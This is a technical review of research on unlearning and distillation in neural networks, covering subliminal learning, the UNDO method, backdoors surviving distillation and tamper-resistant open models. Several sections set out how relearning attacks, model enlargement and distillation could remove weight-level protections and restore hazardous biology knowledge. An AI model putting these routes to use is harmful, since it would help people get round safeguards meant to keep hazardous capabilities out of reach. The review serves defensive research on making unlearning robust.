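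The theorem covers only one small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the effect over a full training run. Their network has ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits using the ten outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial random weights and learned only to match the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, its accuracy on real digits averaged 55%, compared with 10% for guessing. Removing the part of each training step that also helped with digits lowered accuracy to 10%, though the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

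Transfer isn't guaranteed even when the teacher and student start from the same network. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then used it to train a teacher that confused trousers with sandals. The student started from the original network and learned only the teacher's digit outputs. In a small fully connected network, the student confused the clothes about 41% as often as the teacher. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion. In their account, transfer depends on how much of the hidden change shows in the outputs the student copies.

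### Students with and without the teacher's weights

Newer results show that a shared start isn't strictly necessary either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the preferred animal, and the median increase in that probability among those students.

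| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was usually weak, but the largest rise among the unrelated Pythia pairs was 61.1 points. Tang and colleagues note that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also harmed the student's general language ability.

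They also tried distillation with the teacher's full probabilities, on text that the student had written. Students with different starting weights also acquired the preference, and related students had no consistent advantage. The researchers had removed mentions of the animal from the text, but the teacher could still assign a high probability to its name, as with Turin. When they left animal names out of the training objective, transfer fell sharply, and there was almost none from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the seemingly subliminal transfer between unrelated models in this setting therefore seems to be ordinary leakage through the probabilities.

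Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on, and they consider it fragile. Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a single vector that the student learns to add to its internal activations, and reports that plain gradient descent does not produce the transfer. Tang and colleagues, however, obtained transfer with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate.

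The implications for unlearning have to be inferred, because none of these experiments used an unlearned teacher and all the language-model students had been pretrained. Random starting weights probably weaken the subliminal channel without closing it. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, students taken from 2,000 steps into pretraining acquired almost none of the preference, while students taken from 4,000 steps did acquire it. A fresh student would start out unreceptive but could become receptive during a long distillation.

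A more important difference is that the cat-loving teacher shows its preference when someone asks, whereas a well-unlearned teacher has a capability in its weights that its outputs don't show. In the formula, the student receives only JΔ_T, the part of the change that affects the outputs. Lee's fresh students relearned slowly, which is more direct evidence that little of the latent capability passed to them.

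The teacher's own weights are a worse starting point for a student, because an exact copy already has the latent capability. Suppose the developer first damages the copy by adding a small change δ to its weights. The same algebra then applies with −δ in place of Δ_T, so training the copy to match the teacher on any text, even harmless text, tends to move its weights back towards the teacher's. Distillation after light damage could therefore restore some of the latent capability along with the wanted capabilities. This too is an inference, and it holds only if the damage is small enough that the outputs change in proportion to the change in the weights.

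### Traces of training data and backdoors

Earlier privacy research found that a student can reveal information about its teacher's training data. Some engineers had hoped that distillation would protect private data, since the student never sees it. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* with membership inference, which means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. For many examples, their attack on the student worked nearly as well as an attack on the teacher, although average success fell.

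The information reached the student through other examples. In one case, the researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether a picture of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training data, using only predictions on ten other pictures. Only two of these showed birds, but most of the others had similar red colours, which the teacher had learned from the parrot picture to associate with birds. This resembles the leak in the data-center example, though whether one picture was in the training data is much less information than a capability.

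Later studies extend the finding to language models. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students had memorized as many tokens as their teachers for 11.35% of the samples tested, which can include samples that neither model remembered much of. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied teachers that received private records as extra input while grading text written by their students. Newly generated text from the students revealed which records the teachers had received, even where a standard test on fixed answers found little leakage.

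Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger, are a closer parallel to latent capabilities. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) distilled image classifiers with four known kinds of backdoor, using trusted pictures without the triggers. The backdoors worked at least 78% of the time in the teachers but at most 3.5% of the time in the students. The teacher behaves normally on pictures without the trigger, so the student has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour. *INK* also introduces a backdoor triggered by high contrast, which some trusted pictures happen to have. The teacher therefore displayed the hidden behaviour during distillation, and the backdoor worked at least 85% of the time in the students.

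Results for language models are similar but less clear-cut. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors do not reliably survive distillation, but specially designed ones worked in students up to about 60% of the time. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that knowledge of benchmark questions passed to students through text on other tasks. Backdoors that trigger refusals passed only weakly through generated text, and substantially more through the teacher's logits.

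Gaps in unlearning could act like backdoor triggers. Suppose a teacher no longer shows a capability when it answers English questions but still shows it when it completes code. If the distillation text contained enough code of that kind, the student could learn the capability, much as the high-contrast pictures passed on the backdoor. None of these studies tested such a case, but a developer could look for it by examining the teacher's probabilities on the distillation text before training the student.

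## Can the model be partly reset instead of trained from scratch?

A fresh student has to learn every wanted capability again, so distilling into one takes about as many training steps as the original model did. As a compromise, Lee and colleagues damaged a copy of the unlearned model without erasing it completely, then trained the damaged copy to match the undamaged one. They call this method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs.

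### How UNDO works

The developer first trains the model to unlearn the unwanted capability, using an existing method. Lee and colleagues used MaxEnt for their small language and arithmetic models, which had given them the best trade-off between forgetting and retaining. The unlearned model then becomes the teacher, and its weights stay fixed.

Next, the developer copies the teacher and changes every weight in the copy:

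new weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × noise

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old weight is removed, while β sets the size of the noise. The noise comes from Xavier initialization, a standard method for choosing a network's random starting weights. It is added only to the matrices, which hold most of a model's weights. One-dimensional parameters, such as biases, shrink without added noise.

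Finally, the damaged copy trains to match the teacher's probabilities on pretraining text. Training stops when the copy reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or after one pass through the pretraining data, whichever comes first.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 and its noise value is 0.20, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.200 + 0.012 = 0.212. Shrinking removed 0.300 from the weight, and the noise added 0.012. Lee and colleagues used these values of α and β in their main comparison, so most of the damage there came from shrinking the weights, even though the method's name includes "Noise".

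At α = 0, the copy is identical to the teacher and distillation has nothing to correct. Full random initialization requires both α = 1 and β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the old weights are gone, but the new ones are only a tenth of the normal starting size. With α = 1 and β = 0, every weight and every gradient is zero, so training can't start. At any α below 1, each weight still contains a fraction 1 − α of its old value, whatever β is.

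The three-weight network used earlier to explain relearning shows what such a fraction can preserve. It outputs g·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and unlearning set g to 0 but left w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. Shrinking with α = 0.6 and no noise gives w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = −0.4. The table shows the results of repeating the earlier attack, one training step on a single example.

| | Unlearned | Shrunken | Fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
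| w₁ and w₂ | 2 and −1 | 0.8 and −0.4 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| g after one step | 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Output for the attacker's example (correct: 2) | 2 | 0.32 | 0.005 |
| Output for the other example (correct: −1) | −1 | −0.16 | 0.005 |

The shrunken network recovers much less than the unlearned one in this step. But its two weights are still in the right proportion, so it also makes progress on the answer the attacker never supplied. The example leaves out distillation, UNDO's last step, because this network has no wanted capability to rebuild. In a language model, distillation might overwrite what is left of the old capability, or it might strengthen it, because training a lightly damaged copy to match its teacher tends to move the copy's weights back towards the teacher's.

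### How much damage is needed?

To compare settings, Lee and colleagues place each UNDO model on a scale between unlearning alone and data filtering:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P is a model's performance on the unwanted capability after the relearning attack. A score of 0 means UNDO added no resistance to relearning, and a score of 1 means the UNDO model resisted it as well as a model trained on filtered data. In arithmetic, even the model trained on filtered data reaches about 50% accuracy under the attack. If the unlearned model reached 80% and the UNDO model 65%, the score would be (65 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.5.

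The UNDO experiments varied α from 0.1 to 0.8 with β fixed at 0.1, using five random seeds. A higher α damaged the student more, which made it more robust but meant it needed more distillation to recover. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly linearly with the added training, and even α = 0.2 noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean. In arithmetic, meaningful improvement began at about α = 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute.

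The two settings differ in model size, amount of training and task, so the experiment can't show why arithmetic needed more damage. The reason may be that multiplication shares more structure with addition than Korean does with English. Distillation has to restore whatever addition needs, and some of that may also support multiplication. If so, more damage would be needed whenever the wanted and unwanted capabilities are closely related, as they are in biology.

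Lee and colleagues also tested four values of β, from 0.05 to 1, at each of four values of α. α largely determined the robustness and the amount of distillation needed. Standard-size noise helped at α = 0.1, where shrinking the weights by only a tenth does little damage on its own. At most of the higher α values, β mattered less, and in the language setting smaller noise usually worked at least as well as standard noise.

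Changing β from 0.1 to 1 had little effect on relearning, which is surprising when α is large. With α = 0.7, the weight of 0.50 from the earlier example shrinks to 0.15. The noise then adds 0.014 if β = 0.1 and 0.14 if β = 1, so in the second case nearly half of the new weight is random. Robustness probably depends on how weak the old structure is when distillation starts, and much less on how well the noise hides it.

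Shrinking could also slow an attack just by changing the scale of the weights, since networks that compute the same function at different scales can train at different speeds. The attacks used ten learning rates, which should compensate for much of this effect, and the weights can grow back during distillation. Still, these measurements can't separate the effect of lost knowledge from the effect of scale.

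### UNDO against SAM, RepNoise and UNDIAL

Other researchers had already tried to make unlearning robust without a reset. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, prepares the model for small changes to its weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, describes this as a min-max problem. A common way to write it is

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + L_retain(θ) ]

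θ is the model's weights, and L_forget is low when the model has forgotten well. At each step, the training program looks for the change δ to the weights, no larger than ρ, that would do the most to restore the capability. It then adjusts the weights so that the capability would stay forgotten even after this change. But an attacker who fine-tunes for long enough can move the weights further than ρ.

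RepNoise (representation noising) combines unlearning with training that makes the model's internal activations on forget data resemble random noise, so that they hold less information that later fine-tuning could use.

UNDIAL is itself a form of distillation. It takes the model's own outputs on text the model should forget, lowers the logit of the token to be forgotten, and trains the model to match the adjusted outputs. The student starts from the original, undamaged weights.

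Lee and colleagues compared these methods with UNDO in the language and arithmetic settings. They tried eight values of ρ for SAM, eight configurations of RepNoise and twelve learning rates for UNDIAL. For UNDO they fixed α at 0.6 and β at 0.1. They attacked every model for 40 steps and for 500 steps, then compared how well the models performed on the wanted and the unwanted material.

GradDiff and MaxEnt, which have no special protection, started with good trade-offs but lost them quickly. SAM and RepNoise also deteriorated significantly under the stronger attacks. UNDO kept the best trade-off after both 40 and 500 steps, in both settings, and came close to data filtering. It also beat UNDIAL, which suggests that distillation adds little protection when the old weights remain intact. However, UNDIAL learns from different targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of damaging the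 weights.

The methods also used very different amounts of training. At α = 0.6, UNDO needed about 35% of the pretraining corpus to recover in the language setting and about 20% in the arithmetic setting. MaxEnt ran for 100 steps in the language setting and 10 in the arithmetic setting. UNDO's advantage at α = 0.6 doesn't help a developer who can't do the additional training.

### The test on Gemma 2

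Lee and colleagues had chosen everything the small models learned. For a more realistic test, they used Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, and tried to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that the WMDP benchmark measures.

The researchers had trouble with the forget and retain texts that accompany the benchmark. They suspected that the two collections differ in many ways unrelated to hazard, so that a model can learn to tell them apart without forgetting the material the benchmark tests. They had a Gemini model write questions and answers from both collections, which made the formats match. The forget set was the questions and answers on hazardous topics. The retain set was half questions and answers on harmless topics and half Wikipedia text.

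They unlearned each subject with MaxEnt and with RMU, and used the versions that kept the most general knowledge as teachers. They then ran UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrank every weight to three quarters of its value and added no noise. The student trained on about 300 million tokens. Educational web pages and Wikipedia made up 35% each, and nearly all the rest was instruction data written by other language models.

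The seven kinds of attack differed in their data, text formats, text lengths and learning rates. In some, the attacker also shrank the weights slightly before fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues report the strongest attack for each method, which matters because the methods had different weaknesses. RepNoise, for example, was much more vulnerable to attacks that shrank the weights first than to the others. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a benchmark study, similarly found that among the methods that teach a model to reject questions, the one that best withstood fine-tuning on unrelated data did not consistently withstand relearning.

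UNDO slowed relearning in all four combinations of subject and unlearning method, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average. When Lee and colleagues accounted for this loss, UNDO was not clearly better than the other methods. On biology, no other method beat it on both forgetting and retained knowledge, but several offered a similar trade-off. On cybersecurity, it was competitive with the others.

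They also tried larger values of α. The next table shows MMLU accuracy after distillation. Because guessing scores 0.25, the table also shows what share of the original model's advantage over guessing remained.

| α | MMLU accuracy | Advantage over guessing left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 80% |
| 0.35 | 0.37 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0% |

The reported loss of 4.88% is probably in percentage points, because a relative loss of that size would have left accuracy above 0.52. Even at α = 0.25, the student reached only 89% of the original model's accuracy, short of the 95% at which distillation stopped in the small-model experiments. At α = 0.6, which had worked so well in those experiments, the student did no better than random guessing.

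Lee and colleagues think they distilled too little. They used 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion on which Google had trained Gemma-2-2B. To match the 35% needed in the language setting at α = 0.6, they would have had to use 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many. They also lacked Google's pretraining data, which may cover more subjects than their substitute. They expect a company with its own data and enough compute to avoid these problems.

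The student received so little training that this alone could explain the whole loss. But longer distillation may not achieve both aims, because it would restore more general knowledge while also exposing the student to more of whatever hazardous knowledge remains in the teacher's probabilities. Someone could test this on Pythia or OLMo, the open model families from the subliminal learning experiments, because their pretraining data is public. The test would use α = 0.6 and enough distillation to restore the MMLU score, then repeat the same attacks.

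### Targeted damage

UNDO shrinks every weight by the same proportion, including many that have little to do with the unwanted capability. Fabien Roger liked the idea but found the results underwhelming. He had hoped for near-perfect robustness with 1% of the compute used for pretraining, but UNDO needed roughly 30% to get halfway to the robustness of data filtering. He thought damaging fewer, better-chosen weights might come much closer to that goal. Others suggested using interpretability research, which traces how a network computes its answers, to find the weights that contribute most to a harmful behaviour.

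The researchers agreed that targeted damage was promising, but one thought its success would depend on how broad the capability is and how widely the network distributes it. Recalling particular facts often relies on limited parts of a network, which makes facts a good target. Deceiving someone requires a model to work out what is true, what the other person believes and which statement would mislead them. The model uses the same computations for harmless tasks, so damage aimed at deception would probably impair many of those tasks too.

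Forget–Retain Pruning, the method from Chen and colleagues described earlier, is a form of targeted damage. In UNDO's terms, it applies α = 1 and β = 0 to the weights it prunes and α = 0 to all others. The pruned model resisted relearning fairly well but lost some of the abilities it was meant to keep. A distillation step like UNDO's might restore some of them. It might also train the pruned weights to reproduce any unwanted behavior the teacher still shows, so the relearning attack would have to be repeated afterwards to check that the model still resists it.

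### Repeated small doses

Another proposal is to alternate between light damage and short distillation. Without the distillation, ten rounds of damage at α = 0.1 would leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of each old weight, about the same as one round at α = 0.65. But when the damage is light, the distillation after each round may pull the weights back towards their old values.

In informal comparisons, Lee and colleagues found that the student recovered faster when they added all the noise at once, for the same total noise and the same gain in robustness. They think more thorough experiments could change this result.

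Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, extend this idea by mixing fresh random weights into the model at every training step. Each step also improves performance on the retain set and, in some versions, worsens it on the forget set. (Their α is the share of the old weights kept, the reverse of UNDO's definition.) They argue that random weights are harder to train than trained ones, so moving the model towards a random state should delay relearning. They prove this only under assumptions, such as a convex loss, that large neural networks don't satisfy.

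The method worked well in image classifiers. In one test, a network had to forget a random 30% of its training pictures. Tran and Woo compared it with a network retrained without those pictures, averaging the differences in accuracy and in a privacy test. The average gap was 0.024 with noise, compared with 0.050 to 0.115 for four existing methods. The noised classifiers were also slow to relearn.

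The results for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, were less favourable. Tran and Woo added noise to two existing methods for removing nudity. The share of nude images fell from 0.413 to 0.224 with one method and from 0.500 to 0.272 with the other. But the models also seemed somewhat easier to retrain. Tran and Woo's measure of delay, which is higher when relearning takes longer, fell slightly, from 538 to 524 and from 530 to 525.

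Tran and Woo suggest that the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, was responsible, since their theory assumes plain gradient descent and they used a different optimizer for Stable Diffusion. The measure is also ambiguous because it adds up the model's excess error over the whole attack, so it depends on both how large the error was at the start and how fast it fell.

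Their experiments don't settle whether small doses would improve UNDO. They train the model on labelled retain data instead of a teacher's probabilities, and they don't compare their method with UNDO. No independent group appears to have published a direct test of UNDO in 2026.

### Distilling without a reset

Several newer methods also combine unlearning with distillation, but without damaging the weights. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses the original model as its own teacher. The teacher receives an instruction to behave as though it had unlearned a subject, such as the Harry Potter books, and declines questions about it. The student is the same model without the instruction, trained to match the teacher's highest logits on questions about that subject and on unrelated ones. After training, the student declines without the instruction, so a user can't restore the answers by deleting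 it.

This needs little data. Zhong and colleagues used 100 questions to suppress knowledge of Harry Potter and 200 for each of two WMDP subjects. They report that the student resists prompts written to reverse the unlearning. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar approach for models that also process images. When prompted to override the unlearning, a model that relied on an instruction alone recovered much of the suppressed knowledge, while the distilled model changed very little.

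*Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses a different teacher, the main model with two auxiliary models correcting its outputs as it runs. To avoid running all three models, the developer fine-tunes the main model to match the corrected outputs on the forget set.

The methods differ from UNDO in where the student starts.

| Method | Teacher | Student's starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearn-and-Distill | Unlearned model | Random |
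| UNDO | Unlearned model | Shrunken copy of the teacher's, usually with some noise |
| UNDIAL | Original model with adjusted logits | The original model's |
| DUET | Original model with an instruction | The original model's |
| *Divergence Decoding* | Original model with two auxiliary models | The original model's |

Resistance to prompts is useful when people can only talk to a model, but it is weak evidence that the model will withstand retraining. DUET and *Divergence Decoding* start from the original weights, like the student that relearned quickly in the oracle-matching experiment, and their teachers are less perfect than an oracle. Latent capabilities therefore probably survive in their students too.

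Strong forgetting on ordinary tests doesn't change that expectation. *BLADE* (2026), which presents an unlearning method that doesn't use distillation, used a language model to grade answers on the TOFU benchmark. In one test, its method scored 0.970 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, and the runner-up scored 0.828. Both methods did worse under a relearning attack that made one pass through the forget set.

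A good test of these methods would distinguish knowledge that a model learns during an attack from knowledge that was still in its weights. *SHRED* (2026), which describes another method that distills a model into itself, fine-tunes each unlearned model on 40 of the forgotten examples for 200 steps. It also uses those 40 examples to fine-tune a model that was retrained without the forget data. If an unlearned model improves more than the retrained one, the extra improvement must come from knowledge left in its weights.

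UNDO could in principle use DUET's teacher, since the damage step works with any source of outputs. However, instructing the teacher to decline questions may be a poor form of unlearning for this purpose. Roger points out that refusal often affects only the first few tokens of a reply, so the teacher might still accurately predict existing text on the forbidden subject.

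## Does distilling a protected open model remove its protection?

A developer can distill an unlearned model into a fresh network to remove knowledge that remains in the weights but no longer shows in the outputs. Someone who downloads a protected model can likewise use distillation to remove a protection that lies only in how the weights respond to training, because a student that learns from the outputs would not be expected to acquire it. Dionicio, Elahi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* that even weights nobody could modify would therefore not be enough, since an attacker could distill the model into another network and modify that one.

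### What a student copies

An attacker who fine-tunes a model wants each training step to move its outputs in a useful direction. For one small step on one example, the logits change by approximately

−η J Jᵀ (p − y)

Here η is the learning rate, p is the model's list of probabilities, and y is the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. As in the formulas for subliminal learning, J measures how much each output changes with each weight.

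A student that matches its teacher's probabilities begins the attack with the same error, p − y, because the error depends only on the outputs. But the student has a different J, because J depends on how the weights produce those outputs, and the distillation objective doesn't include the teacher's J. Weight-level protections work through J, for example by making some of its entries so large that every training step overshoots.

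The network with one hidden unit from the opening section shows the difference. For positive x it outputs u·v·x, and at x = 1 the product J Jᵀ is u² + v². Suppose someone distills the lopsided version, with u = 10 and v = 0.1, into a student that starts at u = 0.6 and v = 0.4. The student trains in very small steps until it also outputs 1. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so u² and v² grow by equal amounts and their difference stays at 0.2. The student ends at about u = 1.05 and v = 0.95. The table also shows the result of the earlier attack, a single step with a learning rate of 0.1.

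| | Lopsided teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| u and v | 10 and 0.1 | 1.05 and 0.95 |
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| J Jᵀ | 100.01 | 2.01 |
| Output after the attack step | 11.01 | 1.21 |

The student trains as smoothly as the network with equal weights did. It would have reached the same weights if that network had been its teacher, because that network and its actual teacher both output 1.

The protection doesn't hinder the distillation either. It makes the teacher hard to train, but the attacker only has to run the teacher, whose weights stay fixed. The student has to start from other weights, either random or taken from an unprotected model, because training a copy of the protected model would mean training the protected weights.

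### Spectral deformation

The clearest case is spectral deformation, the method of Rosati and colleagues that the opening section described as an almost pure weight-level protection. It enlarges singular values, the stretching factors of the weight matrices, and then cancels out the change with extra layers. In most of their language-model tests, they multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by a large number. Treating ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, takes under 15 seconds.

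The stretching makes the error surface much more sharply curved. Gradient descent is reliable only up to a learning rate of about 1/L, where L is the maximum rate at which the gradient can change as the weights move. Rosati and colleagues prove that enlarging a layer's largest singular value raises a lower bound on L. Many language models also learn nothing at learning rates below about 0.000001, because the updates are too small to have any effect. If 1/L falls below that point, the attacker has no usable learning rate.

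They tested this on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology and scored 20% on the WMDP biology questions. Without the deformation, fine-tuning raised its accuracy above 60% within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, training broke down after about ten steps, and accuracy ended between 17% and 20%. They counted training as broken down when perplexity, a measure that rises as a model's predictions get worse, had doubled. Before any attack, even a multiplier of one billion had changed perplexity by only 0.02.

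A student of the deformed model therefore receives practically the same training signal as a student of the original. A student that started from the original, undeformed weights would already match its teacher almost perfectly, so distillation would barely change it and it would stay unprotected. Sharing starting weights with the teacher helps subliminal learning, but it would make little difference here because spectral deformation cancels its own effect on the outputs, leaving the student almost nothing to learn from it.

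Distillation is probably not the most efficient way around this particular protection. An attacker who knows which kind of protection the developer used can enlarge the model instead. For a small model that originally had 360 million weights, the enlarged version needed about four to ten times as many weights as the deformed one, depending on the multiplier. But that attack works on methods that control training speed through the weight matrices, whereas distillation doesn't require the attacker to know what kind of weight-level protection it is. Distillation would apply equally to a future method that nobody could undo directly.

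### How far this applies to TAR and RepNoise

TAR and RepNoise also change what a model outputs, so a student would inherit part of their effect. Rosati and colleagues applied both to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models by fine-tuning them at several learning rates. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before the attack and the average number of fine-tuning steps needed to pass 60%. The last row shows a different model, which other researchers pretrained on strictly filtered data.

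| Model | Accuracy before attack | Steps at 0.000005 | Steps at 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 48.2% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining | 40.8% | no result given | not reached in 510 | 126 |

Random guessing scores 25% on these questions, so TAR and RepNoise had removed most of the model's visible advantage over guessing. Because this change is in the outputs, a student that closely matches the TAR model's outputs should also score about 29%.

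The additional steps come partly from this lower starting point and partly from the way the weights respond to training. Distillation would remove only the part that comes from the weights. At these learning rates, that part can't exceed about 100 steps for TAR or 25 for RepNoise, the largest differences from the original model. An attacker who can choose the learning rate therefore has little reason to distill either model instead of fine-tuning it directly. Distillation would matter more against a protection that could withstand ordinary fine-tuning.

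The filtered model had no weight-level protection and began closer to 60%, yet it relearned more slowly than the TAR model at both rates for which there are results. The two models differ in other ways, so this is a loose comparison. Still, some of the fresh students that Lee and colleagues distilled from unlearned teachers relearned nearly as slowly as models trained on filtered data. A fresh student of a TAR model could therefore be harder to restore than the TAR model itself, since it would have less to recover, even though its weights offer no special resistance to training.

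The protection would survive distillation only if the hazardous knowledge were largely gone from the teacher's probabilities, and a score of 29% on a multiple-choice test doesn't establish that. TAR's hazardous knowledge could remain in probabilities the test ignores, and a student could still learn it from them.

A student distilled faithfully from a protected model would also copy the damage that the protection does to general ability. Hossain and colleagues found that a published TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Failure to follow the answer format accounted for 8 percentage points of the difference, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

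### What different teachers pass on

The effect of distillation depends on the teacher's outputs. In each row of the next table, the developer has also hardened the teacher's weights against fine-tuning.

| Teacher | What the student gains | What the student lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the dangerous capability | The capability | Resistance to further training |
| Has the capability but refuses to use it | Wanted abilities, refusals that appear in training, and any part of the capability that other predictions reveal | The hardening that kept the refusals in place |
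| No longer has the capability in its outputs | Wanted abilities | The removed capability, most of its latent remains, and resistance to being taught it |

If the teacher shows the capability openly, as a spectrally deformed model that has unlearned nothing does, an attacker can use that capability without a student. Distillation only gives them a version that they can train further, perhaps to extend the capability or adapt it to a particular task.

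The effect of distillation is harder to assess when the teacher is trained to refuse. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models with TAR to keep refusing harmful requests, and concluded that such safeguards leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place. A student can learn to refuse from its teacher's outputs, as DUET's students did. How often it refuses depends on how many refusals its training includes and, judging by the backdoor experiments described earlier, on whether it learns from text or from logits.

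Even if a student refused as reliably as its teacher, its refusals would be no harder to remove than an ordinary model's, because its weights have had none of TAR's training against simulated attacks. The student learns the knowledge that the teacher refuses to share only to the extent that the teacher's other predictions reveal it. They could reveal a lot if Roger is right that refusal often affects only the start of a reply.

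Distillation can't bring back a capability that is absent from the teacher's outputs. The deformed Llama model that had unlearned hazardous biology is an example, provided its probabilities are as uninformative as its test score suggests. Before distillation, an attacker with suitable training material could not have used it to retrain the model, because training broke down within a few steps. A student distilled from that model could learn from the same material at an ordinary pace, but the attacker would still have to supply the missing knowledge.

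That may be less of an obstacle for a narrow capability than for a broad one. Even models trained on filtered data partly learned arithmetic, a narrow capability, under attack. Few people could assemble the data to teach a model an entire science, but teaching it a small set of missing facts or methods would take much less data.

### Has anyone tested this directly?

No one appears to have published a test that distills a tamper-resistant model and then attacks the student. TamperBench, a test suite by Hossain and colleagues, would be a natural place for one. Its nine attacks on open models all act on the protected model itself, and none trains a separate network on its outputs. Eight fine-tune the model on harmless or harmful data, in one or several languages, updating either all its weights or a small add-on. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs.

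Hossain and colleagues ran up to 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied, and the best attack on each model scored above 0.74. The published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. When they applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two. Their test suite can also evaluate models that lack hazardous knowledge, but the study tested only refusals.

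They accept an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. Without this condition, one search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy from 59% to 18%, which would leave it too weak to be much help. A distilled student would have trouble meeting this condition. UNDO's student on Gemma-2-2B kept just under 90% of the original score on the easier MMLU, even though it started from weights that were only partly shrunk, whereas a fresh student would inherit no trained weights.

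Dionicio and colleagues distilled open models, but the teachers' outputs had been altered to make copying less useful. Their experiment tests a defence against distillation, so it doesn't show what happens to tamper resistance when distillation succeeds.

The claim that distillation removes weight-level protection therefore rests on the argument and on indirect evidence. The closest evidence is the oracle-matching experiment, where the fresh student lacked the reference model's readiness to relearn. That readiness lies in the weights, as does the resistance to training that a protected teacher's student would lack. Weaker support comes from image classifiers whose hidden backdoors mostly failed to reach their students. However, none of these teachers had hardened weights.

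Spectral deformation would allow a clean experiment, because it takes seconds to apply and leaves the outputs almost unchanged. Researchers could distill a small model before and after deforming it, using the same random starting weights and text for both students, and then run the same relearning attack on each. If the argument is right, the students should relearn equally fast. TAR would need a more careful comparison because it also changes the outputs. A difference between the students of a TAR model and an ordinary one could come from the removed knowledge rather than the hardening, so researchers would first have to make the ordinary teacher's outputs match the TAR model's.

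### Safeguards in copies of closed models

AI companies have reported large-scale attempts to distill closed models without permission. These cases are relevant to whether refusals and other safeguards pass to a student model, but they can't show what happens to weight-level protection, since the copiers never had the weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic considers models trained on such exchanges "unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. This is a prediction from a company with a commercial interest in stopping the copying, and the post gives no refusal rates for the copies.

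The prediction is still plausible. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, where Claude would seldom have reason to refuse. DeepSeek's exchanges also suggest that a developer copying a model can choose which restraints to copy. They included requests for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, and Anthropic thinks the company probably wanted to train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

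Some safeguards also lie outside the network. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that all major providers filter content as part of their service. A student model may learn from text that has passed through such a filter, but it doesn't acquire the filter, so its new owner would have to build one.

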